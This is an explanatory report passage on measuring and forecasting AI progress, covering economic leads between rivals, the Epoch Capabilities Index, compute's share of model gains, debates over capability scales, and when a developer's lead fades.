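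The same reasoning applies to the distance between two rivals. Sytsma, at the research organisation RAND, models a leading and a following economic bloc after the arrival of AI that can replace human labour. When hardware is plentiful and any initial advantages have faded, two equations describe their gap:

$$\dot x = b\,z - d_x\,x, \qquad \dot z = c\,x - d_z\,z.$$

The leader's advantage in the quality of its AI is $x$, and its advantage in how widely it uses AI is $z$, both as logarithms. Imitation and the spread of knowledge close the two gaps at the rates $d_x$ and $d_z$. A rate of 0.14 by itself would halve a lead in five years. In the other direction, wide use produces data that improve the technology, with strength $b$, and better technology encourages wider use, with strength $c$. When both closing rates are positive, the lead disappears if

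$$d_x\,d_z > b\,c$$

and grows if the inequality is reversed.

Suppose both closing rates are 0.2 and the leader starts with equal advantages in quality and use. If $b$ and $c$ are both 0.1, the lead halves every seven years, and the effect of an early start fades. If they are both 0.3, the lead doubles every seven years, and the effect never fades. After seven years, a lead of 0.6, the size of A's over B, would be 0.3 in the first case and 1.2 in the second, but an index for the starting year alone would show 0.6 in both.

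A lead can also grow if better AI directly speeds up its own improvement, because $d_x$ then becomes negative and the gap in quality widens by itself. The leader can also extend its lead by spending its higher income on hardware, which lets it use more AI and learn more from doing so. A hardware shortage slows the leader at first, but can later protect its lead if the follower can't afford to invest as much. Slow investment in other equipment only delays the growth of a lead when hardware is plentiful.

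Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly drawn parameters, and the lead closed in about a fifth of them. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62 percent of simulations, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. Lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months made such gaps more common but barely changed how often the lead closed.

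Like the results from randomly drawn weights, these shares largely reflect the chosen ranges. The self-improvement parameter was drawn uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, so AI was set from the outset to speed up its own progress in about five eighths of all draws. It did so in 96 percent of the cases that reached a 100-fold gap. Sytsma derived the upper limit of 0.5 by assuming, among other things, that a quarter of the leader's extra software progress would stay out of the follower's reach. Assuming a smaller fraction would have produced fewer runaway leads.

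The comparison between mechanisms is more informative than the totals. A summary for general readers, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a 100-fold gap of about 10 years with self-improvement and about 14.5 years without it. Sytsma also tested a strong package of restrictions on the leader's computing and supply chains, which began once the leader's income was five times the follower's. The package prevented the 100-fold gap in 93 percent of cases without self-improvement but in only 12 percent with it. Earlier action worked better both with and without self-improvement.

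The simulations leave out alliances and the responses of other countries, which could help a follower catch up or shut it out. To tell whether a real lead is growing, Sytsma suggests tracking how fast each side expands its use of AI, how heavily it invests in hardware, and how much its models improve through use. The four-input index covers at most the investment in hardware.

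## Does an input index track what AI systems can do?

Anyone who wants to forecast with an input index has to show that it predicts the abilities of AI systems better than a simpler method would. To test this, an analyst picks a cut-off year and uses only earlier data to set the weights and to fit a line between the input index $I$ and some output index $O$:

$$O_t = a + b\,I_t.$$

The analyst then enters the inputs of later years without changing $a$, $b$ or the weights. The resulting error has to be smaller than that of a straight trend line through the early values of $O$, which needs no input data.

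Suppose the output index rose 10 points a year while the input index rose 1. Chip growth then slows, and the input index rises only 0.8 points a year for the next two years. Extending the output index's past trend predicts 20 more points of output, while the input index predicts 16. If output actually rises by 17, the input index is off by 1 and the trend line by 3. If it rises by 19, the input index is off by 3 and the trend line by 1.

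When every input grows at a steady rate, $I$ is a straight line and the two predictions are identical. Years of smooth growth therefore can't distinguish between them, however well the index fits. An analyst needs data from a period when input growth changed, or from many developers whose inputs grew at different rates.

Algorithmic efficiency can also make the test circular. If an analyst calculates efficiency from capability scores and training compute, and then uses it to predict the same scores, the prediction can't fail. For the years after the cut-off, the analyst has to estimate efficiency from other evidence or extrapolate its earlier growth.

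The four-input index has no forecasting record because it has no standard version. Among related measures, Douglas and Verstyuk's two-input function comes closest to passing a forecasting test, but they fitted its level to data from the same years it was meant to explain.

Forecasts from trend lines can also be wrong. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extended the trend in the best models' scores from September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's scores. The date was deliberately chosen as a hard test, because OpenAI had just released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A four-input index might have done no better, since the change was mainly algorithmic and a count of chips or staff would hardly have revealed it in advance.

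### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Testing an input index over several years requires an output index that can distinguish between models throughout that period. Single benchmarks rarely can, because a weak model and a very weak one both score zero on a hard benchmark, and a few years later two strong models both score close to 100 percent. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

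Its statistical model assigns each AI model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but raising a score from 20 to 80 percent takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

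Researchers can use the formula to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. On the easier one, model P scores 50 percent and model Q scores 73 percent, which puts Q 10 points above P. On the harder one, Q scores 50 percent and model R, which was tested only on this benchmark, scores 73 percent. R is therefore 10 points above Q and 20 above P. In practice nobody knows the difficulties and slopes beforehand, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the capabilities by looking for the values that best reproduce all the observed scores.

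The method depends on overlap between benchmarks, but the data in *A Rosetta Stone* had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The fit was still reasonably good, explaining 81 percent of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Some of the errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that requires interpreting images.

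The scores would fit the data equally well if every capability and difficulty rose by the same amount, or if the whole scale were stretched. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ratios between scores are not meaningful, as with the four-input index.

In November 2026, Epoch AI changed how it fits the statistical model behind the ECI. The old method found the single set of values that minimized squared error. The new one is Bayesian and produces thousands of plausible sets, each with a capability for every AI model and a difficulty and slope for every benchmark. An AI model's ECI is its average capability across the sets, and its 90 percent interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, argues that the new uncertainty estimates are better justified and that AI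 models can be compared directly. An analyst can calculate the share of sets in which one model has the higher capability. This is more informative than checking whether two models' intervals overlap, because an error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty shifts the capability estimates of all models tested on it in the same direction.

Scores also change when new results arrive, because Epoch AI refits them all together. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) puts Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, while *The Epoch Brief* of October 23 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts it at 166. In November, Epoch AI's newsletter gave the new Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it later that month.

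According to Epoch AI, the highest score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. One of the first reasoning models, o1-mini, scored 137, so a rise of 14 points a year would bring the highest score to about 167 by November 2026. Fable 5.2 was about seven points, or half a year, ahead of that trend, though the new fitting method may account for some of the difference.

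### Capability and the logarithm of compute

The ECI's statistical model contains no information about training compute, so researchers can compare the two without building the answer into the data. *A Rosetta Stone* finds that capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. To separate compute from better algorithms, the paper looks at families of models that share a training recipe and differ in size, and fits

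$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b,$$

where $F_m$ is training compute and $b$ stands for the quality of the algorithms. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models each, gave values of $k$ between 0.12 and 0.20 in the paper's original units. One of those units is about 24 ECI points, so a doubling of compute adds roughly 2 to 3.3 points, and 2.8 on average.

Scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026 give an even wider range. If the models in a family are trained on the same amount of data, their training compute is proportional to their size, so their sizes and scores show how much the score changed with each doubling of compute.

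| Models compared | Increase in compute | Gain in ECI points | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion parameters | 10-fold | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion parameters | 8.8-fold | 10.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 to 405 billion parameters | 5.8-fold | 3.5 | 1.4 |

In the last row, returns seem to shrink even on this scale, but the evidence is weak because the 90 percent intervals of the two largest Llama 3.1 models overlap. Cunningham and colleagues use a figure equivalent to 4.5 points per doubling, based on Epoch AI's data. A straight line against the logarithm of compute summarizes past models fairly well, but its slope is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

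The slope determines how much of past progress an analyst attributes to compute. *A Rosetta Stone* estimates that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year and that better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3 with compute held fixed, which leaves a little under half for compute. But the paper's range for the algorithmic part is 0.1 to 0.5 units, so compute could have contributed anywhere from about a tenth to about four fifths of the improvement.

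### Compute, shared progress and company secrets

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give compute a much larger role. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, including each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. They left out reasoning models, which use extra compute when answering; the data did not capture that compute.

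For a score $y_i$, their regression is

$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i.$$

The left side is the log-odds of the score, and $c_i$ is training compute. The term $\delta_t$ is the same for every model released in a period, so it measures algorithmic progress shared by the whole field. The term $\nu_j$ is the same for every model from one company and measures that company's private advantage, or "secret sauce". The residual $\varepsilon_i$ is the variation these terms don't explain.

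Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute. They also attribute 14 to 18 percent of the differences between models to company effects, or 14 to 34 percent when they include results for large and small models separately. The compute and company percentages are shares of different totals.

The frontier figure concerns how the best models reached their scores. Compute accounted for 77 percent of the score of Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88 percent of the score of GPT-4.5, the best of the last. Calculating compute's share of a single model's score requires choosing a starting point, because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero. Calculating its share of the change in score between the two models avoids this problem.

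| Source of the change from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared algorithmic progress | +0.7 |
| Company effects | +0.3 |
| Effects of the individual model | −1.3 |
| **Total (rounded separately)** | **+2.5** |

The score rose from 30.2 percent to 84.6 percent with GPT-4.5. Compute grew about 5,000-fold, which by itself would have raised the score to 89 percent. GPT-4.5 scored lower because it used compute unusually inefficiently for an OpenAI model.

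The company figure concerns the spread of scores among all the models. Compute explains 32 percent of that spread, and 45 percent among major developers. If every model had used the same amount of compute, compute would have explained none of the spread, although no model could have scored well without it. Similarly, shared progress explains only 3 to 10 percent of the differences between models, yet it reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5. Models released in the same period all benefited equally from it, so it doesn't explain differences between their scores.

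Differences between companies and between models are large when converted into compute. Microsoft's models did as well as those of small developers with about a sixtieth of the compute, and DeepSeek's with a little less than half. Within a single company, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Compute, release period and developer together left 47 percent of the variation among all 809 models unexplained. An index of a developer's inputs therefore can't predict the score of any one of its models with much precision, even if the input data are exactly right.

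Compute was probably the largest single contributor at the frontier in these years, but 80 to 90 percent looks too high. The regression uses one slope for models of every size, 0.79 per tenfold increase in compute. Mertens and colleagues found a slope of 0.47 when they looked only at the larger models of major developers. With that slope, the same 5,000-fold increase in compute accounts for 1.7 of the 2.5 points of log-odds, or about two thirds. They also report that adding ten reasoning models made frontier progress less dependent on scale. The training compute figures for many large proprietary models, including GPT-4.5, are outside estimates, though compute remained the dominant factor when Mertens and colleagues removed those models.

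### Straight lines and exponentials

The ECI has risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, while METR's time horizon has grown exponentially. Still, the two measures largely agree about the models. *A Rosetta Stone* fitted the logarithm of the time horizon to capability scores for about 60 percent of the models METR had tested, then checked the result on the rest. Capability explained 85 percent of the variation, compared with a median of 62 percent for individual benchmarks with enough data. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it estimated that a 5-point gain went with a doubling of the time horizon. By that estimate, a gain of 14 points a year corresponds to about sevenfold annual growth in the time horizon.

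Whether returns to inputs diminish depends on the measure an analyst chooses. The next table uses Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 4.5 ECI points per doubling of effective compute, and the AI Futures Project's finding that the leading company's revenue grew tenfold for every 15 ECI points. A hypothetical developer starts with one unit of effective compute, a time horizon of one hour and revenue of $1 billion.

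| Measure | Effect of each doubling of effective compute | Gain per added unit, from 1 to 2 units | Gain per added unit, from 4 to 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | adds 4.5 points | 4.5 points | 1.1 points |
| Time horizon | multiplies it by 1.87 | 0.87 hours | 0.75 hours |
| Annual revenue | multiplies it by 2.0 | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |

The same models show steeply diminishing returns on the ECI, slightly diminishing returns in time horizon and constant returns in revenue. The conversion rates are rough averages from the past, and revenue also grew for reasons other than capability. But better data would not make the rows agree, because the measures are related nonlinearly. The logarithmic form of the four-input index suits forecasting the ECI, while the equivalent product is better for forecasting time horizons or revenue.

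Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that none of the available measures of AI capability is the right one. To say that progress is speeding up, a researcher needs a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same rise in temperature. A benchmark can usually show that one model is better than another, but not by how much, because going from 40 to 50 percent may represent a larger or smaller gain in ability than going from 80 to 90.

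Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that this linearity is an assumption built into the formula. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve counts a rise from 27 to 50 percent as one unit and a rise from 27 to 88 percent as three, and Epoch AI uses a curve of the same shape for every benchmark. If each benchmark could have a differently shaped curve, the data would determine only the order of the models. A straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent fits the scores as well as the logistic curve does ($R^2$ of 0.868 versus 0.864).

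Lewis also doubts that capability is proportional to the time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, this step would exceed all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. On the ECI, the same step was 5 points, about a third of a year's progress. Lewis suggests that time horizons grow exponentially partly because the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. Steady improvement in the difficulty of tasks a model can handle therefore becomes exponential growth when measured in human working time.

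Even the apparent acceleration in 2024 could have come from a change in the tests. That year, benchmark designers began to publish many more tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which may favour reasoning models and exaggerate their progress. Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones on average. METR's task collection also moves from very short tasks to longer ones at about the level models had reached in 2024, so the acceleration it shows may not be independent confirmation. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since models may simply have improved faster. Refitting the ECI using only benchmarks older than the models they tested would help settle the question.

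These objections weaken claims about the shape of the curve more than claims about who is ahead. Rescaling scores without changing their order can turn an acceleration into a slowdown, but it can't put GPT-4 above GPT-5. Researchers can therefore test whether an input index ranks developers correctly even if they disagree about the scale.

### When does a lead in spending fade?

The choice of measure also affects whether a lead lasts. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a frontier developer that spends more on training every year with one on a fixed budget. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms, so the effective compute of both grows exponentially, but the frontier developer's grows faster. Let $P(C)$ be performance at effective compute $C$, and let yearly growth factors be $b$ for the frontier developer and $a$ for the other, with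 $b > a > 1$. Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if the lead eventually disappears for every such pair:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[P(b^t C_0) - P(a^t C_0)\right] = 0.$$

They call a measure "mighty" if the lead does not disappear and "meek" if it does. Any measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers end up close to the limit. Most measures without a limit are meek only if they grow more slowly than $\log \log C$. The logarithm of compute grows in proportion to $t \log b$ for one developer and $t \log a$ for the other, so the gap in $\log C$ widens forever. The gap in $\log \log C$ settles at the constant $\log(\log b/\log a)$, so that measure is still mighty.

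Suppose two developers both start at an ECI of 140, and one improves by 14 points a year and the other by 7. A benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, and the time horizon doubles every 5 points.

| Year | Lead in ECI points | Leader's time horizon, as a multiple of the follower's | Leader's success rate | Follower's success rate | Lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
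| 0 | 0 | 1 | 12% | 12% | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 2.6 | 69% | 35% | 34 |
| 2 | 14 | 7.0 | 97% | 69% | 28 |
| 3 | 21 | 18 | 99.8% | 90% | 10 |
| 4 | 28 | 49 | 99.99% | 97% | 3 |

The lead keeps growing when measured in ECI points or time horizon, but in success rate it peaks early and then almost disappears. Similarly, chess engines keep getting stronger against one another, but one running on a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so extra strength no longer matters to someone who only wants to beat people.

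The four-input index is a sum of logarithms and has no upper limit. If all of the leader's inputs grow fourfold a year and all of the follower's grow twofold, the gap widens by a point a year indefinitely, even when both developers' models already do everything a particular customer needs. An analyst who uses the index to judge whether export controls on chips are working would see a lasting effect, although on tasks where performance has a ceiling the controls would only have delayed the other side.

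The mathematical result applies to the long run, and in the table the follower is far behind for two years. Fogelson and colleagues add that their approach does not fit winner-take-all contests, where even a tiny lead decides the outcome. Secret algorithms would also slow the follower's progress. But as long as some hardware and algorithmic progress reaches everyone, the follower eventually catches up on any measure with a ceiling.

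### Choosing a scale by its use

The best reply to Lewis is that nobody needs a scale for capability in general. A company that wants to hand over tasks can count how many a model completes, or measure the length of the longest one it completes reliably, and an investor can measure revenue. An hour or a dollar is the same size anywhere on these scales, so questions about diminishing returns have definite answers. Lewis accepts part of this reply and considers economic measures the least bad, because what customers pay for a better model shows what it is worth to them.

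The right scale can still differ between two customers with the same task. Fogelson and colleagues imagine one engineer who briefly checks an AI agent's code every few hours and another who wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible. The first cares about the success rate on short tasks and will eventually notice little difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The second benefits from every increase in time horizon. In year 4 of the example, the follower's model fails on 2.7 percent of tasks and the leader's on 0.01 percent. That difference in reliability hardly matters to someone who checks every result, but someone who runs a thousand tasks unattended would get about 27 failures with the follower's model and most likely none with the leader's.

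Tying a scale to a use also limits what the scale can measure. Lewis points out that the time horizon rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, while the productivity effect in METR's studies of software engineers changed only from a 20 percent loss to a 20 percent gain, with many caveats. Revenue reflects prices, marketing and competition as well as capability. An input index that predicts one of these outcomes well may predict another badly, so a designer should name the outcome before choosing the weights.

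### From a score to a named capability

Governments and developers often want to know when AI will cross a threshold, such as doing a software engineer's job or guiding a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. No value of an input index corresponds to such a threshold by itself. Very different developers can have the same score, as shown in the following table, which uses the original weights. Effective compute is again calculated as if each developer puts the same share of its chips into training.

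| Developer | Chips | Talent | Capital | Algorithmic efficiency | Index | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.0 | 16 |
| Mostly chips | 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 32 |
| Mostly talent | 2 | 32 | 8 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 |

The last two developers differ by four doublings of effective compute. At 2.8 to 4.5 ECI points per doubling, their models would be 11 to 18 points apart, or around a year of progress at the frontier. The talent-rich developer may close the gap by inventing better algorithms, but its score today doesn't show when.

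To connect the index to a threshold, an analyst has to estimate two more relationships. The first is between inputs and an output index such as the ECI, allowing for the time between buying chips and releasing a model. The second is between the output index and success at the task in question. Errors in the first estimate can become much larger in the second. If an analyst predicts an ECI of 145, give or take 5 points, the expected score is between 39 and 59 percent on WeirdML and between 25 and 72 percent on ARC-AGI. On ARC-AGI, that means the system could fail most of the puzzles or solve most of them. A forecast should therefore give the probability that AI systems will have crossed the threshold by a certain date.

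A general score can also hide differences in what models are good at. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164), with 170 on mathematics, but lower on software engineering (164 to 167). A threshold for coding therefore needs its own link, estimated from coding tasks.

Benchmarks may not resemble real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

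Once a reliable link exists, it can be more useful than any comparison of leads. Fogelson and colleagues observe that much of the harm from some dangerous capabilities becomes possible as soon as a model crosses a fixed threshold, and further improvement adds little. If the threshold in the earlier example is a 90 percent success rate, the leader crosses it after a year and a half and the follower after three years. A regulator preparing for wide access to the capability therefore has three years, even though the leader is 21 ECI points ahead by then.
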